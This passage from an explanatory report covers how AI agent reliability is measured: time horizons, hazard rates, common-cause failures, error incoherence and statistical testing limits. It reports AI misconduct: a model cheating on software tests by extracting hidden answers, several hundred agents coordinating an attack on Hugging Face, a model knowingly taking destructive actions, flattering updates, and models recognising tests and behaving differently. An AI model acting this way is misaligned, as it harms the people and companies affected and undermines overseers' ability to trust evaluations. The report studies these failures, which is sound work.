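These ratios are imprecise. METR (2026) disclosed that until March 2026 its software fitted the curves with an extra penalty that kept it from finding the best fit, which affects the first two rows. The bigger problem is in the third row, since measurements above 16 hours are, METR warns, unreliable with its current tasks. Only five of the 228 tasks are that long, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's new flagship model GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests* (2026). If a model solves most of the longest tasks, the results give little evidence of where its success rate would begin to fall.

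The problem had already appeared with Claude Opus 4.6. METR estimated its horizon at 12 hours, with a confidence interval of 5 to 66 hours, and METR's David Rein said, "When we say the measurement is extremely noisy, we really mean it" (Lee, 2026, *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*).

METR (2026) found that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more often than any other public model it had tested with the same software, for example by extracting hidden source code that revealed the expected answer. METR's estimate of the model's time horizon ranged from 11.3 hours to over 270 hours depending on how it scored these attempts, and it didn't consider any of the figures reliable.

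METR added longer and more open-ended tasks in November 2026. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), models were weaker at tasks that require judgement than at coding. METR asked the models to design new tests of AI, and its staff considered none of the results useful. A horizon measured on programming tasks may therefore greatly overstate how long a model can work on a research project.

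### Whether the risk of failure falls during a task

In February 2026, Ord changed his mind about the constant hazard rate. Ord, in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, accepted a new analysis of METR's data that used a more flexible curve, the Weibull distribution:

$$S(t) = e^{-(t/s)^k}$$

Here $s$ sets the timescale, and $k$ determines how the hazard rate changes during a task. The rate is constant if $k$ is 1, falls if $k$ is below 1 and rises if $k$ is above 1. $k$ was significantly below 1 for every AI model, typically around 0.6, and was about 0.37 for people.

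With $k$ at 0.6, the 80% horizon is about 15% of the 50% horizon, which is closer to the figures for the two newer models than the half-life model's 32% is. An agent would complete 35% of tasks twice as long as its 50% horizon, compared with 25% under the half-life model, and 6% of tasks ten times as long, compared with 0.1%. However, it would fail more often on tasks shorter than its 50% horizon.

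The new curve does not fully explain the large gap between Opus 4.5's two horizons. Ord had expected a lower, more human value of $k$ to account for it, but the fitted value was similar to those of other models, and he says he is puzzled.

The choice of curve matters most for anyone who needs high reliability. Under the half-life model, Opus 4.5 would reach 99% reliability on tasks of about four minutes. METR's curve, drawn through the same 50% and 80% horizons, gives about seven seconds. Ord notes that the Weibull curve and METR's curve fit the data almost equally well, but the Weibull curve can give a 99% horizon only a twentieth as long. He concludes that 99% horizons are deeply uncertain, even though many practical uses depend on them.

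#### A declining average without declining risk

The value of $k$ also may not reflect what happens inside a task. In the earlier example with easy and hard tasks, the risk per step stayed constant within each task. But the hard tasks failed early, so nearly all the tasks still going after 200 steps were easy ones, and the risk of failure appeared to fall in the combined results. Ord had mentioned this possibility in a footnote to his first paper.

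Zhao's *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (2026) proves that measuring the curve more precisely can't solve the problem. When METR's kind of curve is flat enough that the 80% horizon is at most a quarter of the 50% horizon, a suitable mixture of tasks could produce it whether the risk within each task falls, stays constant or rises. The one exception is at exactly a quarter, where the family of curves Zhao considers excludes a falling risk. For all three models in the table, the ratio is below, at or very near a quarter.

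Repeated runs of the same task can show whether the risk of failure changes as the task goes on. If the risk is constant within each task, succeeding twice at one task is as likely as succeeding once at a task of the same kind that is twice as long, because the agent must avoid failure for the same total time. This holds however much the tasks differ from one another. If the risk falls during a task, one long success is more likely than two short ones, because the second half of the long task is safer than a fresh start. If the risk rises, two short successes are more likely.

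Zhao applied this comparison to METR's published runs and found no model whose risk clearly fell. In the older data, the risk appeared to rise for the five strongest models. In the newer data, it appeared to rise for three of the five strong models for which Zhao could compare runs made at different times. But when Zhao used only tasks whose length METR had measured by timing people, none of the ten strong models showed a clearly rising risk.

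These findings depend on assumptions that METR's data can't confirm, such as that longer tasks are no more likely to be hard than shorter ones. A two-hour task also may not be like a one-hour task continued for another hour. If difficulty grows faster than the time people need, the data would look as if the risk rose within each task. The work is also a preprint by a single author, who relied on AI tools for much of the mathematics. It weakens the claim that agents get safer as a task goes on, but is far from establishing the opposite.

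#### Experiments with the same task at several lengths

Researchers can avoid much of this ambiguity by lengthening a task without making its steps harder. Hou, Zhou and colleagues (2025) had leading language models repeat a simple operation, such as replacing letters according to a rule or adding digits, many times in one answer. Beyond a certain length, accuracy fell much faster than the exponential decline expected if every operation had the same chance of error, so the chance of error per operation must have risen.

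In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (first released in 2025), Sinha, Arun and colleagues gave models a list of words with a number assigned to each, then asked them to keep a running total as new words arrived. Although the task required no planning or outside knowledge, the models' accuracy per step fell as it went on. To find out why, the researchers inserted wrong totals into the record of earlier steps. The more errors the record contained, the more new errors the models made.

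Errors in these experiments therefore depend on one another, in a way that makes long tasks harder than $p^n$ suggests. Using a larger model didn't remove the effect, but reasoning before each answer largely did, which suggests that the effect is a weakness of particular models rather than an unavoidable result of writing one token after another. The tasks were also artificial. In the running-total task, the model got no feedback when its last answer was wrong, whereas a programming agent can run its code and see that it fails.

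### When outputs become inputs

A language model's output at one step becomes part of its input at the next, which engineers call feedback. Feedback can correct errors, as when an agent reads an error message from its own program. It can also reinforce them, as when the false totals led to more false totals.

Conversations have the same structure. *Fusion-fission forecasts when AI will shift to undesirable behavior* (Johnson and Huo, 2026) analysed 207,443 chatbot replies from 3,278 conversations with 19 people, whom it describes as affected by harm. A harmful reply was more likely when more of the earlier conversation was harmful (odds ratio 4.7) and when the user's last message was harmful (2.7), but the length of the conversation made almost no difference (1.04, where 1 means no association).

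If this is right, long conversations are dangerous mainly when something in them has already gone wrong. But the data can't show that a chatbot's earlier replies caused its later ones. A person in distress may keep returning to the same subject, which would produce harmful content both early and late in the conversation. The sample is also nineteen people who came to harm, so it is a poor guide to ordinary users.

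### A formula for the tipping point

Neil Johnson and Frank Yingjie Huo, two physicists at George Washington University, have tried to calculate in advance when a conversation will turn bad. Their formula appeared in the journal *Patterns* in October 2026, and an earlier version, *Competition for attention predicts good-to-bad tipping in AI* (Johnson and Huo, 2026), sets out the derivation.

The formula is based on the lists of numbers, called vectors, that represent text in a model. Johnson and Huo average the vectors of six desirable phrases, such as "The Earth is round", to get a vector $\mathbf{B}$. They do the same with six undesirable phrases, such as "The Earth is flat", to get $\mathbf{D}$. The dot product of two vectors, written $\mathbf{B}\cdot\mathbf{D}$, multiplies their matching entries and adds the results. It is larger when the vectors point in similar directions or are longer.

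Language models combine earlier text through an operation called attention, which gives more weight to the parts that have a larger dot product with the current one. Johnson and Huo simplify the whole model to a single unit of attention. If the conversation so far has a larger dot product with $\mathbf{D}$ than with $\mathbf{B}$, the next phrase is undesirable. If not, it is desirable and joins the conversation, which shifts the balance. When $\mathbf{B}\cdot\mathbf{D}$ is larger than $\mathbf{B}\cdot\mathbf{B}$, each desirable phrase brings the model closer to an undesirable one. The number of desirable phrases before the change is

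$$n^* = \frac{\sum_i (\mathbf{P}_i\cdot\mathbf{B}-\mathbf{P}_i\cdot\mathbf{D})\,e^{\mathbf{P}_i\cdot\mathbf{B}/T_{\text{eff}}}}{(\mathbf{B}\cdot\mathbf{D}-\mathbf{B}\cdot\mathbf{B})\,e^{\mathbf{B}\cdot\mathbf{B}/T_{\text{eff}}}}$$

rounded up to a whole number, or zero if the result is negative. The vectors $\mathbf{P}_i$ represent the parts of the conversation so far, and $T_{\text{eff}}$ is a constant that depends on the model's design.

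Johnson and Huo illustrate this with $\mathbf{B} = (0.8, 0)$, $\mathbf{D} = (0.9, 0.5)$ and a neutral phrase $\mathbf{A} = (0.4, -0.3)$. Desirable phrases bring the change closer because $\mathbf{B}\cdot\mathbf{D}$ (0.72) is larger than $\mathbf{B}\cdot\mathbf{B}$ (0.64). With $T_{\text{eff}}$ set to 1, a conversation that consists of $\mathbf{A}$ twice tips after two desirable phrases. Inserting two phrases with the vector (0.2, 0.2), which points towards $\mathbf{D}$, makes it tip after one, while inserting two with the opposite vector, (−0.2, −0.2), delays the change until after four.

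Earlier content can determine how a model answers a later question. Homeland Security Newswire's *Simple Math Formula Predicts When AI Chatbots Will Go Rogue* describes a test in which researchers asked a model the same questions about vaccines, hurting people and self-harm in two orders. All of its answers were undesirable in one order and acceptable in the other. The change also occurs when the model always picks the most likely token, so random sampling can't be the cause.

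#### The tests and the criticism

The researchers tested the formula on 21 cases, three questions for each of seven openly available models, and it predicted 19 correctly. They then excluded two cases that were too close to the boundary for a clear prediction, which left 18 correct out of 19. In most of the tests, they counted a prediction as correct if it was right about whether the undesirable content would come immediately or later, so the result doesn't show that the formula can find the exact phrase.

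The formula's accuracy is also less impressive than it sounds, because the model usually tipped immediately. In the earlier version of the work, which covered six models, the formula was right in 16 of 18 cases, while a rule that always predicted immediate tipping was right in 13. All 18 cases involve the same three questions.

In Live Science's *Simple math can predict when AI is about to go rogue*, Wei Xing, a lecturer in AI at the University of Sheffield, objects that the formula describes only one small part of a very large system, which he compares to "explaining a whole car by studying one spark plug". He adds that the simplified model can't represent safety training, and that the tests used old, basic models instead of the assistants people use. Johnson replies that these models have the same basic design as the leading ones, and that some were fairly large.

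The largest model had 12 billion parameters, which supports part of Johnson's reply. Xing's point about safety training is harder to answer. Johnson and Huo accept that training can move $\mathbf{B}$ and $\mathbf{D}$ so far apart that a conversation never tips, though they expect new subjects or hostile prompts to bring the problem back. They couldn't test this on commercial chatbots, whose internal vectors aren't public. They cite a study in which 53% of ChatGPT's 1,200 responses to high-risk prompts contained harmful content, but this doesn't show that the formula would have predicted these failures.

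The formula also has practical limits. Nautilus' *A Recipe for Stopping AI from Going Rogue* reports that the formula works less well when several answers compete or when the meaning depends on a negation, as in "the Earth is not flat". Someone must also choose the desirable and undesirable phrases beforehand, so a warning system based on it could check only for dangers its designers had thought of. Still, the approach illustrates how a sudden change in behaviour might be predictable from inside a model, even if it surprises the user.

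### Months of use

Over months, the system itself may change, so its operator can't rely on the error rate she measured at launch. Distribution shift can occur as new customers ask for things the first ones did not, and as people who want to misuse the system learn which requests get through. The operator may also connect the model to new tools or change the instructions that precede every conversation, which alters the model's input even when its parameters stay the same.

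Some assistants also keep a memory of notes from past conversations, which the software adds to later requests. This extends feedback from one conversation to all later ones. Suppose an assistant saves a false note about a customer in 0.1% of its sessions. After 500 sessions, the chance that it has saved at least one is 39%. If nobody removes false notes, the chance that the memory contains one keeps rising. If each session has a 5% chance of correcting them, the formula for recovery applies, and that chance levels off at about 2%.

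The largest changes come when the provider replaces the model. *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023) compared the March and June 2023 versions of OpenAI's GPT-4. Accuracy at telling prime numbers from composite ones fell from 84% to 51%, partly because the June version was less likely to follow an instruction to reason step by step. The older GPT-3.5 improved at the same task over the same period. A user who knew the service only as "GPT-4" could have seen the quality of her results change without changing anything herself.

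Providers don't always notice such changes in advance. In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, the model most ChatGPT users had at the time, and withdrew it within days because it flattered users and agreed with them too readily. OpenAI later said that its pre-release tests, including a trial with a small share of users, had looked good. None of the tests it used to decide whether to release the update measured flattery.

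An AI system's behaviour can change even when the underlying model stays the same. In August 2025, a fault at Anthropic began sending some requests for Claude Sonnet 4 to servers set up for much longer inputs, which made the answers worse. According to Anthropic, the fault first affected 0.8% of the model's requests. After a routine change in how the company distributed work among its servers, the share reached 16% in the worst hour. The model's parameters did not change, so testing it on a correctly configured server would not have revealed the fault.

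An operator can limit these risks by using a fixed version of a model for as long as the provider offers it, and by repeating her tests after every change. If each monthly update has a 10% chance of breaking something she depends on, the chance that at least one does so within a year is 72% without further tests. If her tests catch nine out of ten harmful updates and she goes back to the previous version each time, the chance that at least one gets through falls to 11%.

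## Random failures and systematic failures

An operator who runs one copy of a model mostly needs to know how often it fails. If she runs a thousand copies, she also needs to know whether they fail separately or together. Random failures occur in different copies at different times. A systematic failure occurs in every copy whenever the same conditions arise, so many copies can fail at once even when the average failure rate is low.

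### A thousand copies

Suppose a company runs 1,000 copies of an agent, and each has a 0.1% chance of failing on any given day. If the copies fail independently, the company can expect about one failure a day. Now suppose the copies share a flaw, and an event with a 0.1% chance of happening on any given day, such as a supplier changing the format of its invoices, makes them all fail at once. The average is still one failure a day, but all 1,000 copies fail together about once every 1,000 days, and none fail on the other days.

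| | Independent failures | Shared trigger |
|---|---|---|
| Average number of failures per day | 1 | 1 |
| Days with no failures | 36.8% | 99.9% |
| Days with ten or more failures | 0.00001% | 0.1% |
| Chance of a full year with no failures | practically zero | 69% |

If the agents fail independently, the operator learns the failure rate within weeks and can hire enough staff to deal with the failures, but if the failures share a trigger, she will probably see no failures in a year and may conclude that her agents never fail. Engineers call it a common-cause failure when several components fail together because they share a flaw or a trigger.

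Real systems usually have both kinds of failure. If only a tenth of each copy's risk comes from a shared trigger, all 1,000 copies will fail together about once in 27 years. If the failures were fully independent, this would never happen in practice.

Copies of a model have the same parameters and therefore the same flaws. Sampling makes them act differently only when the model assigns substantial probability to more than one action. If it assigns a 99% probability to a harmful action in some situation, nearly every copy in that situation will take it. Separately trained models do not fail fully independently either, since those Chang and colleagues studied tended to fail on the same harmful requests.

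### Bias and variance

Statisticians have a standard way to separate consistent errors from inconsistent ones. Let a model attempt the same task many times. Its bias is the distance between its average result and the right one, and its variance measures how widely the results scatter around their own average. The average squared error is the sum of two parts:

$$\text{error} = \text{bias}^2 + \text{variance}$$

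Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, used this formula to ask how language models fail. They call the share of the error that comes from variance the error incoherence:

$$\text{incoherence} = \frac{\text{variance}}{\text{error}}$$

A model's incoherence is 0 if it makes the same mistake every time and 1 if its mistakes cancel out on average. Hägele and colleagues measured variance by keeping each model fixed and repeating the task with new random draws, and in some tests also with different worked examples in the prompt. Statisticians often measure variance by retraining a model many times instead.

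For example, suppose a model's programs pass a software test in 70% of its attempts, where a pass scores 1 and a failure scores 0. The average score is 0.7, which is 0.3 short of the target of 1, so the squared bias is 0.09. The variance is 0.7 × 0.3, or 0.21. The total error is therefore 0.30, and the incoherence is 0.21/0.30, or 70%.

For a single test of this kind, the incoherence equals the pass rate. Over many equally weighted tests, it is the chance that a randomly chosen failure would become a pass if the model retried the test. An operator can therefore fix many incoherent errors by rerunning the task, while a model with an incoherence of zero will fail every time it retries a task it failed.

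### How the errors of reasoning models vary

The study tests co-author Jascha Sohl-Dickstein's 2023 idea that more intelligent entities tend to be more of a "hot mess", meaning that a single consistent goal explains less of their behaviour. The researchers ran the experiments in summer 2025 with Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and Alibaba's Qwen3 models, and newer models have since overtaken all of these.

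The models answered multiple-choice questions from MMLU and from GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions. They also fixed problems in real software (SWE-bench) and answered questions about their own conduct, such as how they would respond to being disconnected. Each model attempted each task at least 30 times. On the science questions, the leading models gave a probability for each option, so they could express uncertainty instead of guessing.

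#### Longer reasoning

For all the models and kinds of task, errors were more incoherent when a model reasoned longer or took more actions. Because models reason longer about hard questions, the researchers also compared attempts at the same question. They split each model's attempts at its median reasoning length for that question. Accuracy was similar in both halves, but incoherence was much higher in the half with longer reasoning.

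This comparison rules out the difficulty of the question as the only explanation. It doesn't show that long reasoning causes inconsistent errors, because a model may reason longer on attempts where it has already gone wrong. When the researchers gave models a larger reasoning budget, incoherence fell slightly for every model except Sonnet 4, which also suggests that long reasoning may not be the cause.

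#### Larger models

Larger models made fewer errors, but their remaining errors did not consistently become more or less incoherent. In the Qwen3 family, which the researchers tested up to 32 billion parameters, incoherence fell with size on easy questions. On the hardest questions it stayed level or rose, although that trend was noisy. Google's Gemma 3 models also tended to become more incoherent with size on the hardest MMLU questions, while Meta's Llama 3 models did not.

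Incoherence, the share of a model's error that comes from variance, can rise even when bias and variance both fall. Suppose a small model has a squared bias of 0.40 and a variance of 0.20, while a larger model has a squared bias of 0.10 and a variance of 0.12. The total error falls from 0.60 to 0.22, but incoherence rises from 33% to 55% because squared bias falls by a larger proportion than variance. The Qwen3 models followed this pattern on the hardest questions.

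The paper also includes Sohl-Dickstein's earlier survey of 15 people. Four of them listed 60 AI models, animals, well-known people and organisations. Five others ranked these by intelligence, and the other six ranked them by how well a single consistent set of goals explained their behaviour. Entities ranked as more intelligent tended to be ranked as less consistent. The survey measured only people's impressions, and a large company may look inconsistent because it pursues many goals at once.

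#### A model trained to go downhill

In a more controlled experiment, the researchers trained small networks, with between 47,000 and 5 million parameters, to imitate an algorithm that moves step by step to the lowest point of a bowl-shaped surface. Each network learned from examples to predict the next step from the current position, then took 2,048 steps in a row based on its own predictions.

Larger networks finished closer to the lowest point, and their bias fell much faster than their variance. Hägele and colleagues interpret this to mean that the networks learned the right goal sooner than they learned to pursue it reliably. If the same were true of advanced AI, a powerful model would be more likely to make mistakes while pursuing the right goal than to pursue a wrong one competently.

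The networks in this experiment always chose the most likely token, so the variance came from differences between the 4,096 starting points rather than from sampling. A network that misses the target from one starting point will miss it in the same way every time it starts there, and so will every copy of it. If a thousand copies started from the same point, errors that count as variance in this experiment would therefore be common-cause failures.

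#### Combining several attempts

Averaging a model's answers reduces variance. The researchers collected 320 answers from o4-mini to each GPQA question and averaged them in groups of up to 32. The variance fell in inverse proportion to group size, as theory predicts, and the bias stayed the same. In the software test example, averaging ten attempts would cut the variance from 0.21 to 0.021 and leave the squared bias at 0.09, so the incoherence would fall from 70% to 19%.

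An agent that acts in the world often can't use this remedy, because actions such as payments can't be repeated and averaged. Averaging over different models could also reduce bias if their errors differed, but Hägele and colleagues cite evidence that models' errors become more alike as they get larger and more capable.

### Whether failures will resemble industrial accidents

From these results, Hägele and colleagues infer that "future AI failures may look more like industrial accidents" than the consistent pursuit of a goal that nobody trained the model to have. They imagine an AI that is meant to run a nuclear power plant but gets distracted by French poetry, and the plant melts down. They don't claim such failures would be harmless. They still worry about models that consistently pursue a badly chosen goal because their training rewarded it, and they want researchers to give that problem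 relatively more attention.

Critics object that incoherence measures only the share of the error that comes from variance, not the size of the error. A model with a variance of 0.001 and a squared bias of 0.000001 is 99.9% incoherent, while a broken model that gives the same wrong answer to everything is perfectly coherent. The researchers reply that they deliberately separated the type of error from its rate because they expect the rate to fall as models improve. One of them adds that high incoherence would still be good news, because a model that sometimes pursued a wrong goal would be unlikely to pursue the same one in every copy or for long.

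The arithmetic of pass-or-fail tests weakens this reply. Suppose an agent deletes a company's backups in 1% of its runs, always for the same reason and in the same way. The squared bias is 0.0001 and the variance is 0.0099, so the incoherence is 99%. On such a test, any failure that happens rarely on every task will look incoherent, even if it is purposeful. The measure compares the results of separate runs, so it can't show whether an agent's actions within one run serve a single goal. One of the researchers has acknowledged that consistency across runs is different from consistency within a run, and the revised paper uses the narrower term "error-incoherence".

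Variation between runs may even be part of a good strategy. A skilled poker player bluffs unpredictably so that opponents can't exploit her. Her results would vary widely, though her goal stays the same.

The choice of tasks also limits the inference. Bias is the distance from a target, so the researchers needed tasks with a known right answer, and they acknowledge that this restricts what they can measure about hidden goals. In response to critics, one of them argued that a deceptive model would show up as biased because it would consistently produce the wrong outcome. This is true if the model pursues its goal during testing, but a model that behaves well in every test produces no errors to analyse.

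Another critic thinks that incoherence lumps together failures with different causes. An agent on a long task may lose track of a safety instruction it read thousands of tokens earlier. It may fail to look up a fact that would have revealed the danger. Or it may have all the relevant information and choose the harmful action anyway. An operator could address the first problem by repeating the instruction just before the decision and the second by making the agent check before it acts, but the third would probably need further training. The critic suggests rerunning failed tasks with each of the first two remedies to see how many failures disappear, but reports no results. Hägele and colleagues agree that describing complex incoherent behaviour in more natural settings remains an important problem.

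Critics also complained that the original announcement exaggerated the effect of model size, since incoherence stayed the same or fell in many of the comparisons. The researchers have since revised their summary to describe the relationship between intelligence and incoherence as inconsistent. The link between incoherence and longer reasoning is much better supported. It gives some reason to expect varied failures on long tasks but is weak evidence about whether future models will have harmful goals.

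### Failures with a trigger

A failure rate is an average over the situations in which a model runs. If a failure has a trigger, its overall rate is the share of situations that contain the trigger multiplied by the failure rate in those situations. Suppose a model will follow any instruction that contains a certain odd phrase, and one ordinary request in a million contains it. The overall failure rate is one in a million. An attacker who discovers the phrase can succeed every time by including it in every request, although the model has not changed.

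Triggers can also arise without an attacker. When OpenAI gave GPT-5.6 Sol difficult or impossible tasks, the model went beyond its authorised target about half the time, but its rate of serious misbehaviour in replayed coding work was only 0.135%. The tests measure different behaviour, but they suggest that operators who want to predict misbehaviour should find out how often their agents get tasks they can't complete.

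Evidence from inside the model also suggests that some misbehaviour is purposeful. *Claude Fable 5*, a copy of a system card that Anthropic published in June 2026, describes reckless or destructive actions that the company's Mythos 5 model sometimes took to achieve a user's goal. Anthropic's analysis of the model's internal activity indicated that it recognised these actions as transgressions while it was taking them. A token sampled by chance would not explain that recognition. Sampling may still determine in which runs the model takes such actions, but whatever inclines the model towards them is present in every copy of it.

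#### The Hugging Face incident

An incident in July 2026 shows how strongly the failures of different agents can depend on one another. OpenAI was testing the hacking skills of tens of thousands of agents. The agents ran on several models and were supposed to be isolated from each other. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that roughly 1,200 of them communicated and about 700 of these took part in an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data.

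The agents were unlikely to fail independently, for at least two reasons. Many had been given an impossible task by mistake, so they shared a trigger for failure. They also exchanged ideas and assigned one another work, so misconduct by one agent made misconduct by others more likely. A forecast based on independent failures would have missed both effects.

The 1,200 agents were those that had already found one another, and they excluded the great majority of the agents OpenAI launched, so 58% is not the overall rate at which these models attack outside companies. The counts are also approximate, because METR had to rely on AI agents that it describes as often unreliable for much of the analysis.

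### Models that recognise tests

Testers can find a systematic failure by recreating the conditions that trigger it, unless the model fails only when it is not being tested. Evaluation awareness is a model's ability to tell tests from real use. If a model behaves differently when it recognises a test, its test results do not show how it will behave in real use.

Suppose a model misbehaves in 1% of the situations it classifies as real and in none of those it classifies as tests. If it classifies 90% of tests correctly and never mistakes a real situation for a test, testers will measure a rate of 0.1% when the true rate is 1%. If it instead mistakes 30% of real situations for tests, the true rate is 0.7%, which is still seven times the measured rate. Running a million tests instead of a thousand would make the measurement more precise but no more accurate, because the model's ability to detect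 tests biases all of them in the same direction.

#### How well models recognise tests

*EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i et al., 2026) measured this ability in 12 models. It used 746 records of AI systems at work, 413 from tests and 333 from real use. The models read each record and answered up to five questions, such as whether its main purpose was to get a useful result or to assess the AI system. Each record's score was the share of answers that pointed to a test.

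The researchers then calculated how often a randomly chosen test would score higher than a randomly chosen real conversation, counting ties as half. Guessing would give 50%. The models scored between 76% and 89%, with Claude Opus 4.6 the highest. Within each of the Anthropic, OpenAI and Google families, the newest model was the most accurate, so the problem may grow as models improve.

These figures show what models can do when asked, which may be more than they do unprompted. The question itself may also make a model more likely to judge that it is being tested. In a separate comparison of six models, about half of the answers classified real conversations as tests. The results also depended on who wrote the conversations, and every model judged those by Claude Opus 4.5 the most realistic. On the other hand, a model could deliberately answer wrongly to hide its ability, and Li, Ochwang'i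 and colleagues did not test for this.

#### What models reveal without being asked

Developers also look for remarks about testing in a model's written reasoning. According to *The Evaluation Differential* (2026), Claude Opus 4.7 made such remarks in about 9% of transcripts in one of Anthropic's alignment tests. Anthropic says that its later model Claude Sonnet 5 makes them significantly more often than earlier models. Apollo Research's figure of 50.6% for GPT-6 Astra comes from very different tests, so it doesn't show that Astra is more aware of being tested than Opus 4.7.

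A model's written remarks also reveal only some of the cases in which it is aware of being tested. *Evaluation Awareness*, a set of notes on Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos Preview, reports that the company found signs of this awareness in the model's internal activity in about 29% of transcripts from its main set of behavioural tests.

| Signs of awareness | Share of turns |
|---|---|
| None | 83.0% |
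| Unclear internal signs | 9.4% |
| Internal activity only | 6.5% |
| Written text only | 0.8% |
| Both | 0.3% |

Internal activity clearly indicated that the model was aware of being tested in 6.8% of turns, but the model mentioned it in only about one in 23 of these. The internal method also found no sign of awareness in most of the 1.1% of turns where the model wrote about being tested. The true rate of awareness may therefore be higher than either method's estimate.

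Anthropic considered the 29% low enough that, together with other evidence, it was reasonably confident it understood the model's behaviour in unusual situations. The evidence is less clear for the later Claude Opus 4.8. *Claude Opus 4.8*, a commentary on that model's system card, notes that the model mentioned testing more often than Opus 4.7 and Mythos Preview did, while data from Petri, Anthropic's automated auditing tool, suggested the opposite. *Construct validity of Claude Opus 4.8's system card* argues that Anthropic underestimates evaluation awareness. It adds that most of the models that judged Opus 4.8 came from the same family, so their agreement may reflect shared assumptions. That would be a common-cause failure among the judges.

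#### Whether recognition changes behaviour

A model may recognise a test and still act as it would anywhere else. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) summarises research with mixed results on whether recognising a test changes behaviour. In one experiment, adding or removing thoughts about testing in a model's reasoning changed how often it acted covertly. In another, with openly available reasoning models, similar changes had little or no effect on their answers. When researchers altered awareness by changing a model's internal activity, safety-related behaviour shifted by different amounts and in different directions depending on the model.

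Models often behave more safely when they mention a test, which would make test results too optimistic. But a model may behave worse if it concludes that it is in a simulation where nothing has consequences, as GPT-6 Astra may have done in AISI's test. A tester who finds signs that a model recognised the test therefore can't assume that its real rate of unsafe behaviour is higher than the measured rate.

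Training can make test results even harder to interpret. *The Evaluation Differential* describes work by OpenAI and Apollo Research in which training against scheming (secretly pursuing goals that conflict with the developer's) reduced covert behaviour but also made the models more aware of their situation. Some of the improvement may have come from the models learning to recognise tests. Six days after releasing the system card for GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI expanded its description of the limitations of its alignment tests, adding that the absence of observed failures does not establish that the model is reliable across settings.

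## What testing can establish about rare failures

A test with no failures limits how often a model can plausibly fail on similar requests, though it doesn't prove that the model never fails. Halving that limit takes twice as many requests, again with no failures, so a developer needs a very large test to confirm a very low failure rate.

### The rule of three

Suppose a developer sends a model $n$ requests and it handles all of them correctly. If the model fails each request with probability $p$, independently of the others, the chance of this clean result is $(1-p)^n$. She can calculate how large $p$ would have to be for a clean result to have only a 5% chance:

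$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p = 1-0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{-\ln 0.05}{n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

The approximation works because $\ln(1-p)$ is close to $-p$ when $p$ is small, and $-\ln 0.05$ is 2.996. Statisticians call this the rule of three. After 1,000 tests without a failure, the developer can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below 0.3%, and after 10,000 tests that it is below 0.03%. Hoeffding's inequality gives a margin of 1.4 percentage points for 10,000 tests, about 45 times as wide, because it must hold for any failure rate.

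The 95% describes the method. If many developers used it, at most 5% of them would get a limit below their model's true failure rate. Raising the confidence to 99% changes the limit from $3/n$ to $4.6/n$, so it takes only about 50% more tests to get the same limit. Reducing the limit tenfold takes ten times as many tests. As with Hoeffding's inequality, the tests must be independent.

When some tests fail, the developer can use the Clopper-Pearson interval, which Nazeri, Schmuck and colleagues (2026) apply to language models in *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models*. At a failure rate of $p$, the chance of exactly $k$ failures in $n$ tests is $\frac{n!}{k!\,(n-k)!}\,p^k(1-p)^{n-k}$. Adding up these chances gives $F_{\ge x}(p)$, the chance of $x$ or more failures, and $F_{\le x}(p)$, the chance of $x$ or fewer. If $x$ tests failed, the ends of the 95% interval, $p_{\text{low}}$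 and $p_{\text{high}}$, solve these equations:

$$F_{\ge x}(p_{\text{low}})=0.025 \qquad\text{and}\qquad F_{\le x}(p_{\text{high}})=0.025$$

At the lower end, $x$ or more failures would have had only a 2.5% chance. At the upper end, $x$ or fewer would have had only a 2.5% chance. For 10,000 tests, the intervals are as follows:

| Failures in 10,000 tests | Lower end | Upper end |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.037% |
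| 1 | 0.0003% | 0.056% |
| 3 | 0.006% | 0.088% |
| 10 | 0.048% | 0.184% |

With no failures, the upper end is about $3.7/n$ instead of $3/n$, because the interval allows for errors in both directions, so only half of the 5% applies to the upper end.

### A thousand tests and a billion requests

Now consider a failure that has a probability of one in a million per request.

| Number of requests | Expected failures | Chance of at least one |
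|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.001 | 0.1% |
| 100,000 | 0.1 | 9.5% |
| 1 million | 1 | 63% |
| 3 million | 3 | 95% |
| 1 billion | 1,000 | practically certain |

A failure that occurs once in a million requests will almost certainly not appear in 1,000 tests, but it will occur about 1,000 times in a billion requests. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) note in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* that people send language models billions of requests a day. Finding no failures in 1,000 tests is also compatible with a failure rate of almost 0.3%, or nearly three million failures per billion requests.

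To be 95% confident that the failure rate is below one in a million, the developer needs three million tests without a failure. A large company could manage this for short chatbot replies, since many copies of the model can run at once and another model can grade the results. Testing agents on long tasks is much harder. If each test takes an hour, three million tests would take 342 years on one machine, or about four months on a thousand.

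Real use soon produces far more evidence than any test. A service that handles a billion requests a day could in principle confirm a failure rate of one in a billion within three days. But by then any failures would already have affected users, and the operator would count only those that somebody noticed.

### Targets of one in a billion

Engineers faced the same problem with conventional software decades ago. *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) discusses the best-known target, fewer than one catastrophic failure condition per billion hours of operation for a civil aircraft. The requirement it quotes excluded software faults, but the paper argues that software should meet numerical targets wherever engineers treat other risks numerically. The target is less extreme than it sounds. The paper cites a calculation that a critical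 system with this failure rate would have about a 10% chance of at least one such failure in a fleet of 1,000 aircraft over 30 years, and an aircraft has many critical systems.

The table applies the rule of three to this target and to others the same researchers quote. Two of those other targets are from their later article, *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (2011).

| System | Highest acceptable failure rate | Failure-free testing needed for 95% confidence |
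|---|---|---|
| Protection system of the Sizewell B nuclear power station | 1 in 10 million demands | 30 million demands |
| Protection system of a later reactor proposed for Britain | 1 in 1 billion demands | 3 billion demands |
| Civil aircraft | 1 in 1 billion hours | 3 billion hours (342,000 years) |
| Processor for urban trains | 1 in 1 trillion hours | 3 trillion hours (342 million years) |

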